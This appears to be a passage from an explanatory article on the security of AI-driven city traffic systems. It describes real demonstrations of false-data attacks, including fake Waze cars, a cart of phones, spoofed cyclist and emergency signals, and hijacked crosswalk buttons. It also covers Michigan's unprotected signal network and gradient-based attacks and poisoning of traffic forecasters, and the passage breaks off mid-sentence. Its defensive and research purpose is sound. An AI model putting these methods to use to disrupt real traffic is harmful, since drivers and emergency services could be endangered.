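# Security of AI-enabled smart cities: how attacks on traffic prediction and infrastructure control cause physical harm

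## How a city senses traffic, predicts it and acts on the prediction

A smart city uses networked sensors and software to help run its streets and utilities. Traffic software estimates vehicle speeds on each street, forecasts how they will change over the next hour, suggests routes to drivers and times the traffic lights. Related systems help run water and electricity networks. The artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems consists mostly of trained models, which are programs that engineers have fitted to past data so that they can turn new data into a prediction or a choice.

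Traffic systems control the movement of vehicles, so an attack on one can cause physical harm. The attacker may not need to break in, because a traffic system takes in reports from thousands of street devices and drivers' phones, and some of those reports may be false. Security researchers use the term false data injection for feeding invented measurements to a system without altering the system itself. This can cause a queue that blocks a junction and traps an ambulance. The amount of damage depends on what equipment processes the false data before it affects traffic, so this section first describes how a system works when all its data is accurate.

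### One measurement, from the road and back

Road agencies have used loop detectors, which are coils of insulated wire under the road surface, since the early 1960s. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025) explains that metal above the coil gives rise to eddy currents, which lower the coil's inductance. An electronics unit in a roadside cabinet detects the drop and signals to the traffic-light controller that a vehicle is passing or standing over the coil. In validation tests, the average error in vehicle counts ranged from 4 to 45.5 percent, depending mainly on installation and maintenance. A detector can count two cars close together in a slow queue as one, and electrical interference can make it register a vehicle that does not exist.

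Besides loops, cities use cameras with software that counts vehicles and sorts them by type. Phones and vehicles supply probe data, which are reports of position and speed. Some vehicles also send their position and speed to roadside equipment in vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) reports.

These sources measure different things on the same street, since a loop counts vehicles at one spot while a phone gives the speed of one traveller. Data fusion software matches each report to a stretch of road, groups the reports into short time intervals and combines them into one estimate per stretch. A forecaster, which is a trained model, then uses recent estimates to predict speeds or flows on each road in the near future.

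A routing service turns predicted speeds into travel times. A mile of road takes one minute at 60 mph and two minutes at 30 mph, so a forecast that wrongly halves the speed from 60 to 30 mph adds a minute per mile to the estimate, and a slower side street may then appear to be the quicker route. Many drivers follow the app's directions. *Boston's Chief of Streets Reminds Business Leaders* (Streetsblog Mass, 2025) reports that people in Boston have followed cut-through suggestions from Google Maps and Waze and sped through residential areas. When drivers change route, their cars cross other loops and their phones send data from other streets, and those measurements go into the next forecast. If a false reading leads enough drivers to avoid a jam that doesn't exist, they may create a real one elsewhere, which sensors will then measure correctly.

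Traffic lights are also part of this loop. Some controllers act on a forecast, but many act directly on detector readings.

### What a graph-based forecaster takes in and gives out

Researchers usually treat the road network as a graph, meaning a set of points with links between them. Each point is a sensor and each link is a road connection. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, writes the forecaster as

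Ŷ = f(X; A)

where X holds the recent readings from every sensor along with the time of day, A records which sensors connect to which, and Ŷ is the set of predicted speeds. On METR-LA, a public dataset from Los Angeles, there are 207 sensors and the model takes the last 12 readings from each, or 2,484 speeds. It returns another 2,484, the next 12 for every sensor. At the usual interval of five minutes, that is an hour of history and an hour of forecast. Two other common benchmarks are PEMS-BAY, with speeds from 325 sensors, and PeMS-D4, with vehicle counts from 307.

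The model alternates or mixes two kinds of calculation. One picks up trends over time in a sensor's own readings, and the other blends each sensor's value with those of its neighbours on the graph. Suppose sensor B lies between A upstream and C downstream, and the three report 60, 60 and 20 mph. Traffic at B has not yet slowed, but the low value at C enters the calculation for B, and a model that has learned how queues grow backwards will lower its forecast there. Repeating the blending step brings in sensors two or three links away. Some designs use convolution, some recurrence and some attention, but in all of them one sensor's reading can affect forecasts for several roads. This makes the models accurate, but it also means that a corrupted sensor can distort forecasts for roads other than its own.

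The standard score for a traffic forecast is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual speed. With clean data, the five forecasters that Zhang tested were off by an average of about 2 mph on a chosen five-sensor stretch of PEMS-BAY and 3.8 to 6.5 mph on one in METR-LA. Studies of attacks need both the network-wide error, averaged over all roads, and the target error, averaged over only the roads under attack.

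These benchmarks use data from Californian freeways. City streets have traffic lights, parked vans and far fewer sensors per mile, so the results are good evidence of how the models behave but weaker evidence of how they would perform in any particular downtown.

### Fixed-time, adaptive and learned signal control

Traffic lights work in phases. The 2003 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s national rulebook for signs and signals, defines a phase as the right-of-way, yellow and red-clearance time that belongs to one traffic movement or combination of movements. A cycle is a full run through the phases. Controlling a junction mostly means choosing which phase comes next and how long it lasts.

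Under a fixed-time plan, engineers make those choices in advance. The controller follows a schedule, with perhaps one plan for the morning peak and another for the night. A plan may start the green at one junction a few seconds after the green at the previous one, so that vehicles meet a run of green lights. The Mid-America Regional Council's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), which covers signals in the Kansas City area, says that in some places staff at a traffic management centre can switch to a different plan after a crash or during roadworks. A controller on a fixed-time plan does not respond to live traffic, so it may give a green light to an empty road, but false sensor readings cannot change its timing.

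With actuated control, a detector can start a signal phase or extend it, as when a car waiting in a side street triggers a green light. Adaptive control goes further by continually adjusting the timings across many junctions. London has long used an adaptive system called SCOOT. According to Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, SCOOT uses sensor data to change signal timings to manage queues and help late buses. Engineers wrote the rules and traffic models in such a system, so they can usually work out why it lengthened a green light.

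A reinforcement-learning (RL) signal controller learns its own rule by trial and error, normally in a simulator. It picks a phase, the simulator moves the vehicles, and the controller receives a score, called a reward, that is higher when queues or waits are short. After a very large number of trials, the controller has a policy, which maps sensor readings to signal phases. Many controllers also learn value estimates, which predict the future reward from each choice. The policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, so engineers cannot tell from inspecting it how the controller will respond to an unusual combination of readings.

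Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *MDRC* that reinforcement learning now dominates research on signal control, though most of the results still come from simulation. They built a system that repairs corrupted readings before a controller uses them, and ran it for about nine hours on a test rig with physical roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller. The system never recommended anything outside the permitted signal plan.

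### Why false data cannot normally give everyone green

Signal cabinets also contain a conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit. This is separate hardware that checks the lights themselves and plays no part in forecasting or optimisation. FHWA defines it as a device that detects improper or conflicting signal indications and improper voltages. If crossing movements would both get a green light, the monitor overrides the controller and forces the signals into a safe state, typically flashing lights. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction after such a malfunction, which drivers should treat as an all-way stop.

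The monitor is useful against false data because it does not use traffic data. It compares the signal outputs with a list of forbidden combinations, so a thousand invented cars have no effect on it, even though they can make an adaptive controller hold one green for far too long. The flashing lights also do not depend on a working controller. Under the federal rules in Roundabout Tech's *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, each signal needs an independent flasher that must keep working when the controller is switched off.

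Corrupted data can normally change when a light turns green, but it cannot give crossing traffic a green at the same time, although other kinds of attack might. It can still cause queues that block the junctions behind them, by giving an empty road a long green or a full road a short one. Both are legal signal states, so a conflict monitor will allow them all day.

The guarantee has gaps. Under the 2009 edition of the manual, FHWA recommended conflict monitors on temporary and portable signals, such as those at roadworks, but did not require them. A junction may also broadcast its signal state to connected vehicles by radio, and a wrong broadcast could mislead a vehicle even when the lights are correct. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a US reference design for intelligent transport, describes a check that compares the broadcast with the displayed lights. If they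 disagree, the junction switches to flashing lights and stops broadcasting.

### Operational technology and ordinary IT

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices and websites. Signal controllers are OT, and so are the devices that run pumps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in six other countries. The document lists systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic among the OT that can harm people or property. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An attack on traffic data is therefore a breach of security, but it affects safety only if it has physical consequences.

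The guidance sorts equipment by the Purdue model, a widely used set of numbered layers running from the physical process up to the business. CISA's examples come mostly from industrial plants; the last column here applies the layers to traffic.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | In city traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Loop detectors, cameras, signal lamps |
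| 1: local controllers | Automatic control of one process | The controller in a junction's cabinet |
| 2: local supervisory | Oversight of one process or line | Software coordinating a group of junctions |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Monitoring and support across a site | The traffic management centre and its stored data |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office IT, planning, business decisions | Engineers' office computers, reports, retiming studies |

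According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (the kind behind chatbots) at levels 4 and 5. A traffic forecaster that feeds signal timings is therefore much closer to the equipment than a chatbot in the planning office, and fewer people can catch its errors before they affect the signals.

Traffic systems fit the layers less neatly than factories do. Unlike a factory, which owns its sensors, a city that relies on probe data uses other people's, and the data reach it through a company outside the OT network. Control software is also moving out of that network. Transport for London's *TfL and Yunex successfully complete world leading upgrade* (2024) describes how London moved from its old signal system to a cloud-based one.

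### What the AI decides in 2026, and what it only recommends

London's signal control is near the automatic end of the range. Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026) commits the agency to complete its rollout of new traffic systems and to improve FUSION, the successor to SCOOT, on a network of 6,400 signal-controlled junctions and crossings. FUSION sets signal timings. According to Highways News, it uses a digital twin, a running computer model of the network, and forecasts how an action at one junction will affect the rest. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, reports that FUSION can also use data from connected vehicles and buses. Transport for London applies the term AI to cameras that tell pedestrians, cyclists and lorries apart, and to sensors that FUSION may use in future, but not to FUSION itself. The label matters little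 for security, because the timings depend on live data either way.

Boston uses Google's Project Green Light, an AI tool that works out from phone movements how a traffic signal currently operates and suggests changes, often a shift of a few seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former chief of streets, explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the software has no connection to signal control and that an engineer reviews each recommendation and decides whether to apply it. Since 2024 Boston has made changes at more than a quarter of its 900 signalled junctions and cut delay there by 13 percent on average. It reversed the changes at about a third of the locations, sometimes because the software had the phases wrong or because the real problem was a broken detector.

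Human review of this kind makes an attack with false data harder and slower, because the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone retimed the signal. The protection is incomplete because Google's system also measures whether a change worked, so an engineer who relies on that report is checking phone data against more phone data. Vancouver began a similar pilot on July 17, 2026. Google's recommendations there are also only advisory, and the city does not give Google its signal plans, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

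Bangkok has a mix of fixed and adaptive traffic signals. The Thaiger's *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic* reports that the city's administration counted 578 signalled junctions in February 2026. Of these, 433 still had fixed timings, 71 adapted to loop detectors and 74 adapted to cameras with AI, which lengthen the green for heavy traffic and cut it when lanes are clear. The fixed signals, three quarters of the total, could not respond to a false reading. Their share is falling, with another 50 camera junctions due in 2026. Dubai plans to go further by using AI to predict congestion and then adjusting signal timings to the prediction, as a transport official told local radio in Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026).

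### What an attacker knows

Research on attacks classifies attackers mainly by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its learned weights, and can calculate which change to which reading would change the output most. A black-box attacker doesn't know the internals but may still have considerable access. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the black-box attacker can query the signal controller and observe the phases it picks or the value estimates behind them.

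An attacker with no access to the model can train a surrogate, a model that imitates it, on public traffic data. The attacker finds false readings that fool the surrogate, then feeds them to the real system, hoping it makes the same mistake. Because cities and companies keep their prediction models private, Zhang treats the results of white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model, as an upper bound on what an outsider could do.

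An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Knowing the defence is separate from knowing the forecaster. Adaptive attacks are a harder test of a defence than attacks designed without knowledge of it, because a filter that stops all of those may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

An attacker who knows how a system works may still be unable to change many of its inputs. Experiments also set a perturbation budget, a limit on how many inputs the attacker may change and by how much, and a generous budget can make an attack look easier than it is. Zhang considers it implausible that anyone could corrupt 20 percent of a city's sensors, because each one requires physical or network access. That argument is weaker for probe data, because one person can carry or simulate many phones.

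## How false data and intruders get into city systems

An attacker can get into a traffic system in three ways. The first is to send false reports to a sensor or data service, which anyone with a phone can do. This changes the system's estimate of the traffic. The second is to take over a field device, such as a crosswalk button or signal controller, and change what it does. This usually requires getting within radio range or opening a cabinet. The third is to enter the management network through one weak connection, which can give the attacker control of every junction on the network.

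Only false data attacks work through the traffic prediction model. An intruder who controls the signal controllers can change the lights directly, without first fooling the model.

### Invented drivers on Waze

The navigation app Waze estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) described the first attack on such a service using Sybil identities, which are many fake users controlled by one person. The researchers ran ordinary copies of the app on simulated phones and gave each phone false GPS positions on the roads of their campus in Haifa, Israel.

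Several attempts failed in ways that suggested how Waze interpreted its data. When the researchers parked their fake cars on a road, no jam appeared, probably because a motionless user looks like someone who has opened the app but not yet set off. Fake cars that crawled along the road had no effect either, because traffic on campus is always slow. The attack worked when the fake cars first drove at 70 km/h, which raised the speed Waze took to be normal for the road, and then slowed down. Waze reported a jam at 8 km/h and switched its recommended route to a slightly longer one. Fifteen fake cars were enough, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after they stopped driving.

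The following year, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) found that a single slow fake car could make Waze show a traffic jam if no real users were nearby. The researchers confirmed this on rural roads in six US states and in British Columbia. Waze showed congestion when speeds fell below 40 mph on highways, 20 mph on local roads and 15 mph on residential streets.

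An attacker on a busier road has to outweigh real drivers who report normal speeds, so the researchers tested how Waze combined conflicting reports, a method it had never published. They sent a slow group and a fast group of fake cars past the same point at the same time, varied the number of cars in each group and read the speed off the map. Waze displayed a speed only when it detected congestion, so in the main tests even the fast group had to drive slowly enough to count as congestion. On highways, for example, the slow cars drove at 10 mph and the fast ones at 30 mph.

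The results did not fit a plain average. They fitted a formula that gives extra weight to the larger group:

S = (S_major × N_major + S_avg × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

Here S is the speed Waze displays, N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_avg is the plain average speed of all the cars.

If three fake cars at 10 mph and two real ones at 65 mph cross the same stretch of highway, the plain average is 32 mph, but the formula gives about 19 mph, far below the 40 mph threshold. With two fake cars and three real ones, the plain average is 43 mph and the formula gives about 56 mph, so no jam appears. Giving the minority less weight limits the effect of genuine outliers, such as one phone on a bicycle, but it also lets an attacker who can create a majority of fake cars produce a false jam.

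Wang and colleagues used small scripts instead of simulated phones to run 1,000 fake vehicles on one modest server, which took 2 percent of its processor. They simulated all 1,000 driving along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it until the test ended. In a smaller test, three slow cars that repeatedly looped back kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes despite two fast cars on the same road.

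Those two fast cars were also fake, because the researchers did not want to mislead real drivers. They worked mostly between 3 and 5 am on roads with almost no users, scanned the area continuously and stopped if anyone came near, which happened twice. They also chose places with plenty of alternative routes. The university's ethics board reviewed the plan. The Haifa team had accepted somewhat more risk, since real Waze users drove on the campus, but it declined to test fake road closures. Because of these precautions, nobody has measured how many fake cars it takes to outweigh real commuters on Waze at rush hour. The formula suggests that the attacker needs more cars than there are Waze users passing the spot, which may not be many, since only some drivers use the app.

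Waze diverted drivers around a false jam only if it estimated that the detour would be faster. False jams on Waze did not appear on Google Maps, but invented accidents and roadworks did, within about two minutes.

### What Waze changed, and what would stop fake cars

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to Google before they first wrote them up. They had also found that fake vehicles could secretly follow a real user from home to work, a problem that Waze's later changes reduced. From April 2016, the app sent positions only while the user was driving, and it hid where each trip began and ended. The researchers estimated that this cut the location data from a typical user to about a tenth. In its documentation, Waze gave saving energy as the reason. The changes did little about false congestion, because an attacker could still make a fake car appear to be driving.

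Both teams concluded that a service has to check where a phone really is. Ben Sinai and colleagues proposed comparing the reported position with the location of the mobile mast that serves the phone. An attacker would then need real SIM cards near the target road, but mobile operators might charge for the checks.

Wang and colleagues proposed using drivers' phones to confirm that nearby cars are real. Waze would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and a nearby phone report the code it received. In road tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98 percent of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. A script on a server cannot receive the code, so fake cars can be used to confirm only each other or phones that the attacker carries around. Over time, the confirmations link real users into one large, well-connected group, with only a few links to the fake ones.

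The researchers tested the idea in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker carried one real phone, the method ranked a random fake user as less trustworthy than a random real user more than 98 percent of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. The meetings between drivers were synthetic, so these numbers might differ in an actual city.

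### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

One person can move enough real phones to create false traffic jams on a map. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart of 99 phones through the streets of Berlin, and Google Maps showed traffic jams where he walked. According to The Next Web, he did this in the summer and released the results months later, for the fifteenth birthday of Google Maps in 2020. The phones were second-hand, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's award description for *Google Maps Hacks*.

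Each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating with Google Maps, Weckert said in an interview reported by Android Authority. All 99 phones sent their true location and speed, so a location check would have passed every phone in the cart. Google wrongly assumed that each phone, or at least a good share of them, represented a vehicle.

The trick worked only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. The jam disappeared if the cart stopped, much as the parked fake cars in Haifa had failed to register on Waze. If even one vehicle passed at normal speed, the map showed traffic flowing normally again. Under the formula inferred for Waze, 99 slow phones would easily have outweighed one fast car, so Google Maps was evidently combining its reports in some other way, and a formula inferred for one service can't be assumed to apply to another.

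The festival said the work diverted cars onto other routes, but it was describing an artwork and gave no count of drivers who turned off. Google replied playfully in public and welcomed creative uses of its maps. Weckert told Android Authority in an interview that the company had not contacted him directly. He said his point was that small, simple hacks can defeat complex systems, even when their developers have been careful with encryption.

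### Fake cyclists and fake ambulances

False data can also reach traffic lights through wireless vehicle detectors buried in some roads. In 2014, Cerrudo, a researcher at the security company IOActive, showed that an attacker could imitate one type of detector to manipulate the timing of the lights. Some of those detectors had to be dug up to receive a software fix.

Several Dutch cities connected traffic lights to phone apps that announce an approaching cyclist, so that the light can turn green sooner. The app's message works like a V2I report. In 2020, Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn of the Dutch security company Zolder found that two of these systems did not check who sent the messages and could not tell one cyclist from another. The researchers could therefore report an endless stream of cyclists from anywhere, and they used these false reports to change real lights. One of the systems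 was used in about ten municipalities. Van Duijn said that more than a hundred traffic lights might have the flaw, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020).

Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future* compares the effect to someone holding down the button at the crossing. The controller shortened the cyclists' wait as far as its settings allowed, and gave them a green light at once if there was no other traffic, so cars got a red light for bicycles that didn't exist. The lights never gave crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Talking Traffic, the partnership of local authorities and app makers behind the project, made the same point in its defence and took the apps offline to improve them. Zolder notes that the relevant technical standard already allowed for signed messages, which would let a traffic light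 check the sender, but the systems the company examined did not use signatures properly.

Neelen said at the time that faking an ambulance would be more serious. Four years later another Dutch researcher, Alwin Peppels, did roughly that using KAR, an older short-range radio system. Dutch emergency vehicles and buses have used KAR since 2005 to request a green light as they approach. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reports that Peppels built a device that imitates an emergency vehicle's transmitter and used it to turn a red light green from a distance. He presented the work in The Hague on October 2, 2024. The attacker needs radio equipment and must be within range, but does not need to break into the signal controller, which treats the request as genuine. According to heise online's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, one attacker could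 affect several junctions at once.

Tens of thousands of Dutch traffic lights have the flaw, and experts expect replacing the equipment to take until 2030. Workers can often swap the radio receiver without taking down the lights, because it sits in a separate box. The replacement has been under way since 2016, according to the trade publication Computable, although some reports presented it as a response to Peppels. The new equipment consists of Talking Traffic systems, which Computable describes as resistant to the latest methods of attack. They belong to the same programme as the apps that accepted fake cyclists in 2020. Because the new system uses the internet instead of radio, neither an ambulance nor an attacker needs to be near the junction, so its security depends heavily on whether it checks signatures.

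### Crosswalk buttons with factory passwords

In April 2025, pedestrians who pressed crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, heard AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Someone had replaced the buttons' audio files, which normally announce when it is safe to cross.

A public records request by the Palo Alto Daily Post revealed the cause. Emails showed that Caltrans, the state's transportation department, had never changed the manufacturer's default passwords, according to Hernandez in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*. The manufacturer had advised Caltrans and Menlo Park to use strong passwords. Caltrans then found other junctions with the same problem and changed those passwords too.

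Older crosswalk equipment was not affected. An engineering professor told the newspaper that changing its audio would require opening a central box on the street. The newer buttons accept a wireless connection from a nearby phone, which helps cities maintain them but also makes them easier for others to alter if the factory password is still in use.

The Independent's *Hackers replaced crosswalks messages with Elon Musk's voice due to 'weak password'* reports that Palo Alto found altered voice messages at 12 junctions but said the signals otherwise worked normally. The city switched off the voice feature at those junctions, although blind pedestrians depend on it to know when they have the right of way. A false "walk" message would have been far more dangerous than the joke messages the attackers played.

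In March 2026 someone altered two crosswalk buttons in Denver to broadcast obscene messages about President Trump. City officials told Denverite (*How hackers got Denver crosswalks to hate on Trump*, 2026) that the buttons were newly installed, still bagged and not meant to be in use. However, they had recently received power and still had the factory password, which the city later learned was easy to find online. An attacker can target a device as soon as it has power, but cities usually don't consider it live until the public can use it.

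### One radio link, a hundred junctions

For *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) worked with a Michigan road agency to find out what an intruder could do to a whole network of traffic signals, beyond the single crossing that a crosswalk button affects. The agency ran just under a hundred signals. They were too far apart to connect cheaply by cable, so the agency linked them by radio to each other and to a central management server.

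The radio links had no encryption, and every device on the network still used its default login. The controllers also lacked a security update that the manufacturer had issued without mentioning the flaw it fixed. The agency was only partly to blame, because the manufacturers had made some passwords impossible to change. Changing the password on one type of radio stopped the manufacturer's configuration software from working.

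The researchers obtained the same model of radio that the agency used. They used it to connect to a junction more than half a mile away, and through that junction they reached the controller at another. An intruder could send commands to every signal from any single point on the network. The attacker would need patience, some money, and equipment that manufacturers do not normally sell to the public, but would not need to touch anything on the street.

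Once connected, the researchers could change how long each light lasted, freeze the lights in their current state or leave instructions in the controller that would keep running until someone removed them. With the agency's agreement, they demonstrated several attacks at a real T-junction.

The conflict monitor prevented crossing streets from having green lights at the same time, and it would also override the controller if a yellow or red light was too short. An intruder could still turn every light red or make the greens uselessly short. An intruder could also trigger the monitor with one remote command, which would put the junction into flashing mode until a technician visited to restore it. An attacker could therefore disable junctions faster than crews could repair them. To show green in all directions, an attacker would have to open the cabinet and remove the monitor.

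Ghena and colleagues thought an attack would be more likely to go unnoticed if the intruder only shifted the timing of each junction slightly relative to its neighbours. The network could then perform as if the city were managing it badly. Boston had estimated that retiming 60 junctions in one district would save $1.2 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what deliberately poor timing might cost.

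The study covered one agency's equipment and is now twelve years old. The researchers argued that other networks probably had similar weaknesses, since Cerrudo had found comparable flaws in another manufacturer's products. They also found several controllers of the same model that anyone could reach over the public internet. When they told the controller's manufacturer about the flaws, it replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, which did not include security. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) told state transportation departments about the study and repeated known ways to protect the link between the control centre and the street. Many agencies may have fixed these problems since then, but the Denver buttons still had their factory passwords in 2026.

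### Demonstrations, pranks and hostile acts

Most of these cases were demonstrations. The Michigan team had the road agency's cooperation. The researchers who tested Waze did so without asking permission, but they took care to keep real drivers out of their experiments, or, in Haifa, mostly out. The Dutch researchers wanted to expose the flaws they had found, and Weckert was making art.

The crosswalk incidents appear to have been pranks, though nobody has publicly established who was behind the Californian ones or why they did it. In CBS Colorado's *Denver crosswalks hacked to transmit vulgar anti-Trump messaging*, a cybersecurity expert at Metropolitan State University of Denver says that similar pranks are common on electronic message signs at roadworks, and that weak or default passwords are nearly always the reason. Someone with worse intentions could use the same access.

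None of these cases was a hostile attack on a traffic forecaster or on a reinforcement-learning signal controller. Such an attack may still have happened, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to be publicised. A crosswalk hacked to swear at pedestrians quickly makes the news, while a false jam that fades after half an hour looks like any other jam. Cities also have reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses. Austin, Texas, evaluated the security of its traffic lights in 2011 but treated the results as confidential, according to Ghena and colleagues.

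## How a few false readings mislead a traffic forecast

The evidence about attacks on traffic forecasters comes from experiments in which researchers change some of the speeds recorded on real roads and measure how much worse the forecast becomes. These experiments don't affect any drivers or traffic lights.

On Waze, fake cars changed the speed displayed for the road at their reported location. A forecasting model can magnify a false reading because it has learned from past data that a modest slowdown often comes before a queue. A modest false slowdown can therefore lead it to predict a serious jam, sometimes on neighbouring roads too.

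### The attack as an optimisation problem

Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, wrote the attack as a search for the most damaging set of false readings:

maximise L( f(X′; A), Y ), where X′ differs from X at no more than η sensors, and by no more than ε at each

X holds the true readings and X′ holds the altered ones. The forecaster f and the map of links A are the same as before. Y holds the speeds that actually follow, and L measures the forecast error. The limits η and ε together form the perturbation budget.

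There are more than 10^40 ways to pick 32 of the 325 sensors in the PEMS-BAY dataset, so an attacker can't try them all. Someone with a copy of the model can instead calculate the gradient, which shows how much a slight change in each reading would raise or lower the forecast error. Liu and colleagues used it to rank the sensors and kept the most influential 10 percent. They then moved each reading from those sensors a small step in the direction that raised the error, recalculated the gradient and repeated this five times, cutting back any change that went over the limit.

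A real attacker doesn't know the future speeds, Y, because they haven't happened yet. The researchers therefore used the model's own forecast, plus a little random noise, as a stand-in for Y. If the model is normally accurate, readings that push the forecast away from its usual value will mostly push it away from the true speeds too. The researchers also estimated the newest readings from older ones, in case the attacker couldn't get the newest ones in time.

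The researchers scaled speeds to run from 0 to 1 and set ε, the limit on how far an attacker could change a reading, at 0.5, or half the full range. If speeds range from 0 to 70 mph, an attacker could change a reading by up to 35 mph. The paper describes the changes as imperceptible to humans, a phrase from research on images, but an engineer would probably notice if a sensor's reading fell from 60 to 25 mph while the traffic around it kept moving.

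### What the 2022 attack achieved

On PEMS-BAY, false readings at 10 percent of the sensors raised the network-wide error of a forecaster called Graph WaveNet from 1.975 to 6.133 mph. Liu and colleagues call this a performance degradation of 67.8 percent, which understates it. They divided the rise by the attacked error:

(6.133 − 1.975) / 6.133 = 0.678

Dividing the increase by the normal error instead, as most readers would expect, gives a rise of 211 percent, which means the error tripled. A reader who took 67.8 percent as an ordinary increase would think the error had gone from 2.0 to 3.3 mph.

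The attack raised the error much less on METR-LA, the Los Angeles dataset, from 6.35 to 7.94 mph, an increase of a quarter. The effect also varied by model. On PEMS-BAY, the same method roughly doubled one forecaster's error and multiplied another's by more than seven.

Those attackers had a copy of the model. When the researchers instead planned the attack on a surrogate with a different design, the error on PEMS-BAY still rose from 1.98 to 4.56 mph. Other researchers had already attacked forecasters without a copy. Zhu, Feng and colleagues queried the model in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* assumed no knowledge of the model's architecture.

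Selecting sensors carefully added surprisingly little to the forecast error. On PEMS-BAY, the error was 6.13 mph with selected sensors and 5.90 mph with sensors picked at random, with the rest of the method unchanged. An attacker who can reach only certain sensors may therefore cause nearly as much error as one who can choose among them all.

### How an error spreads to neighbouring roads

Blending neighbouring values spreads a false reading along the road. Suppose traffic is moving at 60 mph past a long row of sensors, and an attacker makes one of them report 20 mph. Each blending step gives a sensor half of its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. After one step, the attacked sensor has a value of 40 mph and the sensors on either side have 50. After two steps, the false reading has affected five sensors, with the attacked sensor at 45 mph, its neighbours at 50 and the next pair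 at 57.5.

Plain averaging spreads the error without adding to it, so the shortfalls in this example still sum to 40 mph. But if a slow reading at one sensor has usually come before much slower traffic at the next, a trained model will learn weights that enlarge the shortfall as it spreads.

Liu and colleagues observed the spread on PEMS-BAY during the morning peak, when accuracy fell by 60.4 percent at the attacked sensors and by up to 47.2 percent at neighbouring ones. If they calculated these percentages the same way as the 67.8 percent, the error grew 2.5-fold at the attacked sensors and up to 1.9-fold at the neighbours.

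They also proved a limit on how far the output can move:

D² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) × ε² × η

D² is the sum, over all sensors, of the squared change in the model's output. The square root is easier to read:

D ≤ (λβC)^L × ε × √η

- η is the number of attacked sensors. Because of the square root, an attacker needs four times as many sensors to double the limit.
- ε is the largest change at each sensor. Doubling it doubles the limit.
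- C is the node degree, meaning the number of links at the best-connected sensor. A false reading at a busy interchange has more places to go than one on a quiet road.
- λ and β limit how much a layer can magnify what it receives. λ covers the layer's learned weights, and β covers the simple function that each layer applies to its result.
- L is the network depth, the number of blending layers. It is an exponent, so every extra layer multiplies the limit by λβC again.

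The proof bounds the effect of the false readings layer by layer. At the start, only η sensors differ from the truth, each by at most ε, so the squared differences sum to at most ε²η. In each layer, a sensor takes in values from at most C neighbours and passes its own value to at most C others, which together can multiply the sum by up to C². The weights and the function can multiply it by up to another λ²β². Repeating this for L layers gives the full expression.

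This formula gives an upper limit on the damage, and the limit can be far too high to be useful. If λ and β are 1, with four links per sensor and two layers, (λβC)^L is 16. If an attacker then changes 32 sensors by 0.5 each, the limit on D is 45. But even if all 325 forecasts swung from one end of the speed scale to the other, D would be only 18. The limit is too high partly because the proof assumes that every link passes on a neighbour's full value, while many forecasting models take an average. In the experiments, raising ε increased the error only up to a point, after which the error levelled off and then fell slightly.

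### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also corrupt the forecaster's training data so that the model learns false traffic patterns, which is called data poisoning. Forecasters are exposed to it because operators often retrain them on fresh data, sometimes every hour according to Liu and colleagues.

Papers use the term "poisoning" in different ways. A survey of transport systems by Wang, Wang and Ban includes false data that disrupt real-time decisions in its definition. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) limits the term to attacks on training data, and distinguishes attacks that spoil most of a model's predictions from those that change only a few chosen ones.

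Planning a poisoning attack is harder than planning false live readings, because every change to the data produces a different model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, treat it as one optimisation problem inside another. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems, and this is a different team from the one that tested Waze.) The inner problem is ordinary training, which turns a dataset x into a model S(x). The outer problem is the attacker's:

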